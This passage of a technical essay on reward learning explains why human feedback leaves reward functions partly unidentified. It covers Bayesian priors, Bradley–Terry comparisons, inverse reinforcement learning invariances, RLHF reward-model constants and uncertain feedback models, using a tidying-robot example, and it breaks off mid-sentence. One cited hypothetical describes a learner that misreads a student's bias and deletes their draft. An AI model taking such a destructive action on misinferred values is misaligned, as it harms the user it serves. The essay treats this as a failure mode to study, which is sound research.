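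The shape can also suggest false precision. Moon and Schorfheide show that in large samples the usual Bayesian intervals exclude parts of the estimated identified set, while standard non-Bayesian confidence sets extend beyond its edges. For the robot with a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for $w_2$ runs from −0.7 to 2.7, so a reader might think the comparisons had made an owner with $w_2 = 3$ improbable. The robot with a correlation of −0.5 would report −2.7 to 0.7 from the same comparisons. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside the interval, which here would show that the comparisons had ruled out no value of $w_2$.

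### Why these data can't test the conditional prior

When two models disagree, the natural response is to see which one predicts better. A Bayesian does this by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the data before seeing them. In a model with an unidentified part, that probability is

$$p(D) = \iint p(D \mid \phi)\,p(\phi)\,p(\lambda \mid \phi)\,d\lambda\,d\phi = \int p(D \mid \phi)\,p(\phi)\,d\phi$$

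The conditional prior integrates to one and drops out, so two priors with the same marginal distribution for $\phi$ give every possible dataset the same probability, however much their distributions for $\lambda$ differ.

The usual tests all fail for this reason:

- **Bayes factors.** A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the data. Here it is exactly 1 for every dataset.
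- **Held-out accuracy.** The predicted probability of a new answer is $p(D, \text{new answer})/p(D)$. Both terms are the same under the two priors, so the predictions are too.
- **Calibration.** Models that always issue the same forecasts are equally well calibrated.

The three robots with different correlations are in this position. They share a prior for $w_1$, so no record of speed comparisons could give a reason to prefer one robot's beliefs about the neighbours to another's. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, call the conditional prior the "unrevisable" component. Because the data cannot test this component, their robust Bayesian method can vary it without changing the fit to the data.

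If two models also differ about $\phi$, the data can separate them, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose robot X's prior for $w_1$, the weight on speed, is a normal distribution centred on 2 and robot Y's is one centred on 0, both with variance 1. X's prior for $w_2$ is centred on 0 and Y's on 3, and both treat the weights as independent. If the owner's $w_1$ is 2, the Bayes factor approaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, in favour of X. This is entirely due to X's better prior for $w_1$. Somebody who chose X because of its Bayes factor would also get its belief that owners are probably close to indifferent about the neighbours, for which there is no evidence.

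Whether the conditional prior can be tested depends on the kind of data. Suppose the robots with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 have both learned that $w_1 = 2$, and the owner then compares two runs that differ only by one unit of noise. The robot with the positive correlation gives the quieter run a 70% chance of winning, while the other gives it 30%. If the owner picks the quieter run, that one answer favours the robot with the positive correlation by a factor of about 2.4.

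### Is identification a matter of degree?

Many Bayesians have thought that identification matters less to them than to other statisticians. Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". A non-Bayesian who maximises the likelihood finds that infinitely many values of $w_2$ fit the data equally well and has no estimate to report. The Bayesian robot still has a proper posterior, with a mean and an interval, and can choose the action with the highest expected reward.

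This settles whether the robot can act coherently on its beliefs, but not whether the owner's feedback influenced the beliefs that matter, and the calculation may give no sign of the problem. In *Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* (2022), an exchange among statisticians, Liza Semenova describes fitting a model in which only the product of two parameters affects the data. With a uniform prior on each parameter, the software converged well and issued no warnings. San Martín and González say that where parameters have a substantive meaning, Bayesian analysis without identification gives only "illusory solutions". That seems too harsh if the analyst explains which part of the answer came from the prior, but it is fair if the analyst presents the posterior as learned from the data.

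Another reply is that the distinction between identified and unidentified parameters is too sharp to be useful. Gelman (2014), in *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?*, treats identification as a matter of degree and suggests measuring how far the posterior for a quantity has moved from its prior. Definitions that rely on infinite data don't help someone with a small dataset, and a barely identified parameter can cause as much trouble as an unidentified one. In the 2022 exchange he adds that, with proper priors, "everything's a little bit identified" and nothing is completely identified.

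Formal identification can help little in practice. Gustafson considered a study that uses two imperfect tests to estimate how common an exposure is. The parameters become identified if the study covers two groups with different rates of exposure. But in one case with 2,000 subjects, an overall rate of 30% and a difference of ten percentage points between the groups, the estimated rate was still typically off by about twelve percentage points.

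Measuring how far the posterior has moved does not solve the robot's problem, though, because $w_2$ can move a long way without any evidence about it. Semenova mentions a proposed rule that treats a parameter as weakly identified if its prior and posterior overlap by more than 35%. When the prior correlation is 0.5, the overlap for $w_2$ is about 59%, so the rule correctly flags it. When the correlation is 0.9, the overlap falls to about 19% and the rule no longer flags $w_2$, even though the robot has still seen only speed comparisons. The original proposal applied the rule only to uniform priors, and Semenova notes that the threshold would be hard to adapt to others. The rule can also wrongly flag an identified parameter if the prior was accurate and confident, because the posterior will then hardly differ from it.

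In the comments on Gelman's post, a reader named Radford defends the standard definition, in which a model is unidentified if two parameter values produce the same distribution of data, and sees no need to involve the prior. Gelman answers that Bayesian inference has no strict division between prior and likelihood, so a definition that relies on one depends on an arbitrary choice. This objection does not affect the central result, $p(\lambda \mid \phi, D) = p(\lambda \mid \phi)$. The equation means that the data and $\lambda$ are independent given $\phi$, which is a fact about the joint distribution of the data and parameters, however one divides it into prior and likelihood.

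That independence also suggests a better diagnostic than the distance between prior and posterior. Semenova describes data cloning, in which the analyst copies the dataset $K$ times and fits the model as if the copies were new observations. If the data can determine a parameter, its posterior variance should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/K$. For the robot with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of $w_1$ would shrink towards zero as $K$ grew, while the variance of $w_2$ would level off at 0.19.

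## What feedback leaves open when its source is understood

Even when a learner has the right feedback model and unlimited feedback, many reward functions can fit that feedback equally well. The learner's choice among them then depends on its prior. The oldest and most extreme example dates from 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning and observed that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Under that reward, every action is optimal, including whatever the person did.

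*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts Ng and Russell's proposal to choose a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the data give no reason to prefer a large margin, so the rule works like a prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) classifies the rule as a heuristic that is justified mainly when the aim is to imitate the person.

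Assuming that people make mistakes at a known rate also rules out the zero reward, since someone who cared about nothing would act at random. Other ambiguities remain, and mathematicians now have a fairly complete list of them.

### Changes that make no difference to the feedback

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding ten to every reward makes no difference, as in the earlier example. A language model's reward model has more freedom, because developers usually train it on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If $r(p, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $p$, then

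$$r'(p, y) = r(p, y) + c(p)$$

fits equally well for any function $c$. One reward model might score two answers to a medical question 5 and 4, and two answers to a cookery question 1 and 0. Another might do the reverse. Both predict that people will prefer the better answer 73% of the time in each case, and no comparison within a prompt could favour either model.

The scale of the reward can also be undetermined. Suppose that people differ in how reliably they pick the option they value more, and add a parameter $\beta$ for reliability:

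$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x) - r(y)]\big)$$

Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. If the owner of the tidying robot picks the faster run 90% of the time, the difference in reward between the two runs is 2.2 if $\beta = 1$ and 1.1 if $\beta = 2$. The learner can determine the scale of the rewards only if $\beta$ is already known.

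Two further changes arise when actions have consequences over time. Let $R(s, a, s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Now give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and set

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

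This is potential shaping. Over a whole sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the additions cancel, apart from the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total shaping reward depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so shaping can't change which behaviour is best. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$, the kitchen has potential 5 and everywhere else has potential 0, the robot gains 4.5 for entering the kitchen and loses 5 when it leaves a step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, that loss is 4.5, which cancels the gain.

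The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Someone who plans ahead cares about an action's average reward, so any $R'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s, a, s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s, a, s')\big]$$

for every state and action leads to the same choices. Suppose a door sticks half the time. Trying it might be worth 4 if it opens and −2 if it sticks, or −2 if it opens and 4 if it sticks. The average is 1 either way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution.

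### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also worked out exactly which changes go undetected with each common type of feedback. Their results assume that the learner knows the environment, has the right feedback model (including how noisy the person is) and has unlimited data. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A noisily rational person favours better actions but doesn't always choose them, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

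| Feedback | Changes to the reward that the learner can't detect |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly optimal person, in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Choices of a noisily rational person, in every state | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changes to steps that no trajectory can reach |
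| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Changes to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling; changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

Redistribution is missing from the comparison rows because a person comparing two trajectories can see whether the door opened, while someone choosing an action has to average over both possibilities.

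Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better run whether it is slightly better or far better. A noisy person makes fewer mistakes as the difference grows, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often they make mistakes. But this only works if the noise follows the assumed formula exactly.

The fourth row comes close to a solution, because rewards for impossible steps rarely matter, but it requires the person to compare fragments of any length, including a single step against nothing. With language models, people compare only finished answers to the same prompt, so the constants $c(p)$ remain.

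*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result in the second row to environments with infinitely many states and actions. It uses a related model of noisy behaviour and rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Two such rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes to events that the person reaches with probability zero.

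Assuming that the reward depends only on the state reduces the ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the environment's transitions satisfy a certain condition. But the assumption assigns zero prior probability to all other rewards, contrary to Cromwell's rule. It excludes, for example, the reward of an owner who cares how the robot carries a glass to the kitchen as well as where the glass ends up.

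People may also judge by several standards at once. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two options are incomparable, which people tend to do when one option is better in some respects and worse in others. In the paper's feedback model, the probability of each answer depends on the sum of the differences across objectives and on how spread out those differences are. Unlimited comparisons therefore identify the sum, but not the separate objectives.

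With two objectives, the learner mainly can't tell which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the feedback. For example, if one run is 3 units better than another on the first of three objectives and equal on the other two, the differences are (3, 0, 0). Differences of (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same spread, so each answer has the same probability under both sets of differences, and the learner can't tell whether the run is better or worse on the first objective.

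### Options, features and situations that never came up

The table assumes that people have given every piece of feedback of the relevant type, but real datasets have gaps. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a correct Bradley–Terry model is guaranteed to recover preferences only for the pairs compared in the data. If people compare soups with soups and cakes with cakes, the learner can score the items within each group perfectly. But adding 10 to every cake's score would not change its predictions for any of those comparisons, so they can't determine whether anyone prefers cake to soup.

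Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a number called connectivity. For a list of separate items, it is zero exactly when the comparisons split the items into groups with no links between them. For a weighted sum of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero if some combination of features never differs within a pair, as in the robot's speed-only comparisons. Their bound on the learner's error has connectivity in the denominator, so it gives no guarantee when connectivity is zero.

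They also measured connectivity in real data by training four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four models on comparisons from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test comparisons (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (largely safety) | 3.3 | 74.0% |
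| PKU-SafeRLHF (largely safety) | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety datasets have the lowest connectivity and gave the worst results, but the relationship is loose. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and the four datasets differ in many other ways. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger differences in reward, which make pairs easier to rank. None of the four connectivity values is zero, so coverage is thin rather than missing.

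A feature can also vary in every pair and still remain unidentified, if it always varies together with another. Suppose that faster runs are always noisier, and that each extra unit of speed costs the neighbours exactly one unit of quiet. The owner's choices then depend only on $w_1 - w_2$. If the true weights are 2.2 on speed and 3 on the neighbours, the robot learns that the difference is −0.8. Many pairs of weights fit this, and they disagree as soon as the owner buys a quieter machine that makes speed harmless to the neighbours:

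| Weight on speed | Weight on the neighbours | Chance of picking a fast, noisy run | Chance of picking a fast run with the quiet machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3 | 31% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 31% | 50% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

Drago and colleagues cite the general requirement that the feature differences between compared options span every direction. Here the differences all lie along one line, so a dataset can fail the requirement even when both features vary a great deal.

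Demonstrations also leave gaps. A noisily rational person occasionally tries everything, so endless demonstrations would cover every reachable state, but a perfectly optimal person visits only the states on the best paths. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in other states is then nearly unconstrained, except that it can't make leaving the best paths worthwhile. If the owner could go out onto the balcony but never does, the robot can infer that the balcony isn't worth the trip, but it can't infer this if the balcony door is locked all winter.

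### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues offer a simple test for whether any of this matters. Let $f(R)$ be the feedback that a person with reward $R$ would give in the long run, and let $g(R)$ be the decision that $R$ recommends. The ambiguity is harmless for that decision if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

In other words, any two rewards that the feedback can't separate must lead to the same decision. Whether a dataset passes this test depends on $g$ as well as $f$.

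The comparisons used to train a language model's reward model don't determine the constant $c(p)$ for each prompt. This is harmless if a developer uses the scores to choose the best of several answers to one prompt. But if the developer sends the lowest-scoring 1% of all answers to a human reviewer, the constants affect which answers are sent. The reviewer could see mostly answers about cookery, or mostly answers about medicine, just because of those constants.

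Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all the rewards that fit noisily rational behaviour rank all policies (rules for choosing actions in each state) in the same order. This holds as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. A robot that works in the flat where it learned, and discounts the future as its owner does, can therefore use any of these rewards without changing how it ranks policies.

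Optimal behaviour guarantees less, because the rewards that fit it all agree about the best policies but can disagree about the rest. Suppose an owner with a broom, a mop and a vacuum cleaner always cleans the floor with the broom. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three tools fit this behaviour, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 2. The difference doesn't matter while the broom works, but if it breaks, the robot can't tell from this behaviour which of the other two the owner prefers. A noisily rational owner would sometimes have used the other two, and the robot could have ranked them by how often each was used.

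Error-free comparisons can fail the test even when nothing changes, because they may reveal only the order of the owner's preferences. Suppose the owner prefers a spotless room to a tidy one, and a tidy one to a broken vase. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit that order, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The robot can either tidy safely or attempt a deep clean, which is equally likely to produce a spotless room or a broken vase. The deep clean is worth 1.5 on average under both sets of rewards, so it is worse than tidying under the first set but better under the second.

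With several objectives, the test depends on how the user weighs them. Drago and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for the equally weighted sum of the learned objectives is also best for the equally weighted sum of the true ones. But if a user asks the system to consider only the first objective, the two explanations in the earlier example lead to opposite choices, because the run is 3 units ahead under one and 1 unit behind under the other.

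### The same rewards in a new environment

Redistribution is harmless only while actions keep the same probabilities of leading to each result. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a grid. In training, the floor is slippery. An agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3, and the other three directions work the same way. In the new environment the floor is dry, and the agent goes exactly where it intends. These numbers reproduce their example:

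| Where the agent ends up | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | −3 |
| Up-right or down-right | 0 | 3 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | 0 | −3 |
| Left | −3 | 3 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 under $R_1$ and (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1 under $R_2$. Trying to go left is worth −1 under both, and trying to go up or down is worth 0 under both. The two rewards therefore predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it never changes their relative odds from the prior. On the dry floor, going right is worth 3 under $R_1$ and −3 under $R_2$, and going left is worth the opposite. A robot would go right there if its prior favoured $R_1$ and left if its prior favoured $R_2$.

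The example illustrates a general problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two environments differ in even one state, some of the rewards that fit the training behaviour always disagree about policies in the new environment as much as their distance measure allows. This holds even when the environments are almost identical, because redistribution can make the rewards for individual results arbitrarily large while keeping the average fixed.

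A change in the discount rate does the same to potential shaping. Suppose the robot can go from the hall straight to its dock, for a reward of 1, or go through the kitchen. Its owner, who has a discount rate of 0.9, demonstrates the job. Two of the rewards that fit are:

| | Hall to kitchen | Kitchen to dock | Value of the kitchen route at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
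| First reward | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Second reward | 18 | −18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The second reward adds potential-based shaping to the first, with a potential of 20 on the kitchen. At the owner's discount rate, going to the kitchen is optimal under both rewards. If the manufacturer makes the robot more patient, with a discount rate of 0.99, going straight to the dock is optimal under the second reward.

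The problem is harder with real people, because they don't seem to discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1 + kt)$. In its example, with $k = 1$, someone is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the later benefits have a reward of $30$. At the start, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they would rather go home.

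A system could try to help this person by learning their reward and then planning with a constant discount rate, which would avoid such reversals. Skalse and Abate show that behaviour alone generally doesn't provide enough information for this, even if the system has an exact model of how the person discounts and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. In almost any environment where every episode ends, and for any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has different best policies at the constant rate, unless that rate equals the weight the person gives to rewards one step away.

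These theorems describe what could go wrong, and a learner might usually do better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on this for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, so redistribution plays no part. It bounds the learner's loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in the old ones, and more demonstrations in the old environments don't reduce it.

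They then ran simulations in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The simulated expert followed the learner's feedback model exactly, so any failure came from the ambiguity or from limited data. Every method did about equally well when the training environments were all equivalent, but methods that saw only one environment stopped improving when the environments were diverse. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments averaged 0.18 for a reward learned in one environment and 0.03 for a reward learned by rotating through ten. Learning a reward in one environment was no better than copying the expert's behaviour there, which gave a loss of 0.15.

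Demonstrations from varied environments therefore help, but a learner that has only one environment must rely on some preference among the rewards that fit. On the slippery floor, most people would guess $R_1$ rather than $R_2$, because "go right" is a much simpler goal. Skalse and Abate note that a learner that favours simple rewards may well end up close to the true reward if true rewards tend to be simple. That assumption about people's values seems reasonable for many tasks, but the learner can't check it against the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* instead defends a default choice that minimises the average error over the rewards that fit, but this average depends on weights that the behaviour doesn't determine either.

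## What feedback leaves open when its source is uncertain

A learner that is uncertain about its feedback model must use the same answers to infer both what the person values and how to interpret those answers. The answers may determine only some combination of the two, with the rest still depending on the prior, even when the feedback directly concerns the value in question.

### Signals of unknown accuracy

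Acemoglu and colleagues study two learners who watch the same endless sequence of signals. The world is in one of two states, and each signal takes one of two values. In the standard model, the learners know how often each value occurs in each state, but here they have a prior over those frequencies as well as over the state.

Suppose the tidying robot has a green button and a red one, and its owner presses one of them after every quiet run. An owner who cares about the neighbours presses green 70% of the time, and one who doesn't presses it 30% of the time. But the owner may have mixed up the buttons, in which case the two percentages swap. Robots A and B both give a mix-up a probability of 10%. As before, A starts with a 10% probability that the owner cares, and B with 90%.

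After enough presses, both robots know the long-run share of green, $\rho$. Their odds that the owner cares then approach

$$\frac{P(\text{cares})}{P(\text{indifferent})} \times \frac{f_1(\rho)}{f_0(\rho)}$$

where $f_1(\rho)$ is the probability that the robot gave in advance to a long-run share of $\rho$ if the owner cares, and $f_0(\rho)$ is the same for an indifferent owner. (If the share can take any value, these are densities.) The first factor is the prior odds. The second comes from the robot's prior beliefs about accuracy. The presses supply only $\rho$, which picks out the point at which to evaluate that second factor.

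If the share of green is 70%, either the owner cares and uses the buttons correctly, or the owner is indifferent and has mixed them up. So $f_1(0.7) = 0.9$ and $f_0(0.7) = 0.1$, and the odds that the owner cares rise by a factor of nine and then level off.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the owner cares | 10% | 90% |
| Limit if the robot is certain about the buttons | 100% | 100% |
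| Limit if it gives a mix-up a probability of 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| Forecast that the next press is green, in the limit | 70% | 70% |

The last row shows the kind of agreement that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees. Both robots initially gave positive probability to long-run shares of 70% and 30%, and to no other shares, so the theorem applies. They still disagree about the owner, because their beliefs about the owner given $\rho$ are conditional priors, which the presses can't change.

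With a continuous prior that allows every accuracy between 0 and 1, the second factor is always finite and positive, so no share of green can make a robot certain. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, shows that agreement can be restored even if the learners don't know the accuracy, as long as they are certain that it is above one half. Agreement then depends on giving zero prior probability to the possibility that the accuracy is one half or less, which Cromwell's rule forbids.

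Even if green counts in favour of caring, more green can sometimes count against it. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments are faulty. Similarly, an owner who presses green after every run, including the one that broke a vase, might be pressing whichever button is nearer.

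### Small doubts and large disagreements

Even a small doubt about accuracy can leave a large disagreement. For example, suppose robot A is 99.9% sure that the buttons' accuracy is between 69.5% and 70.5%, and robot B is 99.9% sure that it is between 71.5% and 72.5%. Each spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 1. The share of green turns out to be 72%.

Robot B expected this from an owner who cares, so its odds that the owner cares rise by a factor of about 100,000. Robot A expected 70%, and with unlimited data, chance can't explain a share of 72%. Only the 0.1% of A's prior allows for it, and there a share of 72% is as probable for an indifferent owner as for one who cares. Robot A concludes that the buttons are uninformative and stays at 10%, while B is practically certain that the owner cares.

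Before the first press, each robot was almost certain that it would learn the truth and that the other would not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model is fragile in this way. For any such model, they can construct ever smaller doubts under which both learners remain nearly certain that they will end up disagreeing substantially. In their example, with priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the final disagreement is at least 1/3 for every sequence of feedback. The effect requires both the doubt and a difference in what the learners expect. If A and B had used the same narrow range, their disagreement would have vanished as the doubt did. The result is also weaker if more green can never count against caring, because each learner then gives lasting disagreement a substantial probability, but not one close to 1.

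For smoother kinds of doubt, the outcome depends on how fast the learner's probability density falls away from the accuracy it expects. Suppose robot A now expects an accuracy of 90%, robot B expects 70%, and the share of green is 70%. That share is 20 percentage points from the 90% that A expects if the owner cares, and 60 points from the 10% that A expects if the owner is indifferent. The outcome for A depends on how much more probable it considers a 20-point miss than a 60-point one.

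- If A's density is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smaller miss is about nine million times as probable, and the factor grows without limit as the curve narrows. A becomes nearly certain that the owner cares, and agrees with B.
- If the tails of A's density fall like $1/x^2$, the smaller miss is nine times as probable, because it is three times smaller. Shrinking the scale doesn't change this ratio, so A rises from 10% to 50% and stays there, however little it initially doubted the buttons.

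Agreement generally returns as the doubt shrinks if the distribution has exponential tails, as the normal distribution does, but not if it has polynomial tails, as the Pareto and $t$ distributions do. Even a learner that uses a normal distribution can end up with a $t$ distribution if it is unsure of the variance. In this smoother case, the lasting disagreement is small if the two learners expected nearly the same accuracy.

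The disagreement may also take time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubt is small enough, the learners' beliefs come close together and stay close for any chosen length of time before separating. In one calculation, with doubts of about one in a thousand, the expected disagreement fell at first, then began to grow quickly toward 5/9 after about 30 signals. Two value-learning systems that agree after a moderate amount of feedback may therefore disagree after more.

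### Planners and rewards

When the feedback is human behaviour, the learner is uncertain about much more than a single accuracy. People misjudge probabilities, forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, and a learner trying to infer their values has to separate these failings from their aims. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much a learner can infer about those aims from behaviour alone.

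In this model, a pair $(p, R)$ describes a person. $R$ is the reward function, and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner is assumed to know the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It then looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$.

Every reward function $R$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Without some restriction on planners, then, the behaviour excludes no reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how serious this could be. Whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

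A natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they name three degenerate pairs that are hard to beat:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns $\pi$ | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
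| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Gets the worst result every time |

No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") recovers the policy from the pair. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so those are almost as simple as any pair that fits.

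A learner that has somehow excluded these three still faces another problem. If $(p, R)$ is the true pair, let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then applies $p$. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. Under this pair, an owner who skilfully avoids disturbing the neighbours is described as one who wants to disturb them and fails every time.

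The two pairs can still differ in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the true pair starts out about a thousand times as probable as its negative. But that ratio depends on the programming language the designer chose, and no behaviour will change the ratio.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and sometimes within one person from day to day.

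These points seem weaker than the rest of the argument. The true pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe may be the shortest description of everything that happens. But this would help only if the processes in a brain divided neatly into a planner and a reward, which is doubtful. The objection also does not rule out the negated pair.

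### How much must a learner assume?

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. From this, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set would let a learner infer the rest from data.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested some ways to learn human biases. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the wrong bias, such as a strong preference for immediate rewards, might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might even delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

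Their first assumption is that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The negated pair also satisfies this assumption, so they further assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The second version would solve the problem for the robots with the buttons. Suppose both robots are sure that the owner dislikes broken vases. If the owner usually presses red after a breakage, both can conclude that the buttons are not mixed up, and they will become certain about the neighbours. This works only if the owner uses the buttons in the same way after a breakage as after a quiet run, which is the first assumption. Economists use a similar method. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a server in a game who receives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Knowing the reward makes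 it easier to infer what the server believes.

In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, simulated people with various biases moved around a small grid, and a neural network learned how they planned. Learning the bias led to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the accuracy lost this way outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues used 2019 networks and expected better ones to help, but assumptions would be needed with any network.

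The learner may need much less when it knows the form of the person's irrationality and is uncertain only about its degree. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) considers two competing players who are noisily rational to an unknown degree. It proves that their behaviour reveals both the reward weights and the degree of rationality if the learner knows the overall size of the weights, the behaviour provides enough independent equations to solve for them, and the players don't choose uniformly at random. Even if the assumed size is wrong, the method recovers the relative importance of the features.

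Other biases are harder to separate from circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies confirmation bias, which often appears as faster learning from positive feedback than from negative. Someone who only watches cannot tell a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

Mistaken beliefs raise the same difficulty. Suppose the owner picks a fast, noisy run over a slower, quiet one 83% of the time, and the weight on speed is known to be 2.2. The owner may put a weight of 0.6 on the neighbours and be sure they are at home, or put a weight of 3 on them and think there is only a 20% chance that anyone is there. The choices reveal only the product of the weight and the probability, which is 0.6 in both cases. In the second case, a robot that assumes the owner is well informed will fit every choice but underestimate the weight by a factor of five. When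 the neighbours' car is in the drive, the robot will make far more noise than the owner wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that some predictions about new situations still hold under a wrong assumption of this sort, though others don't.

### Attention, defaults and reward

Comparisons seem to leave less room for such problems, because the person only has to pick the better of two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that they run into the same trouble as soon as people differ in how closely they look. The feedback model is

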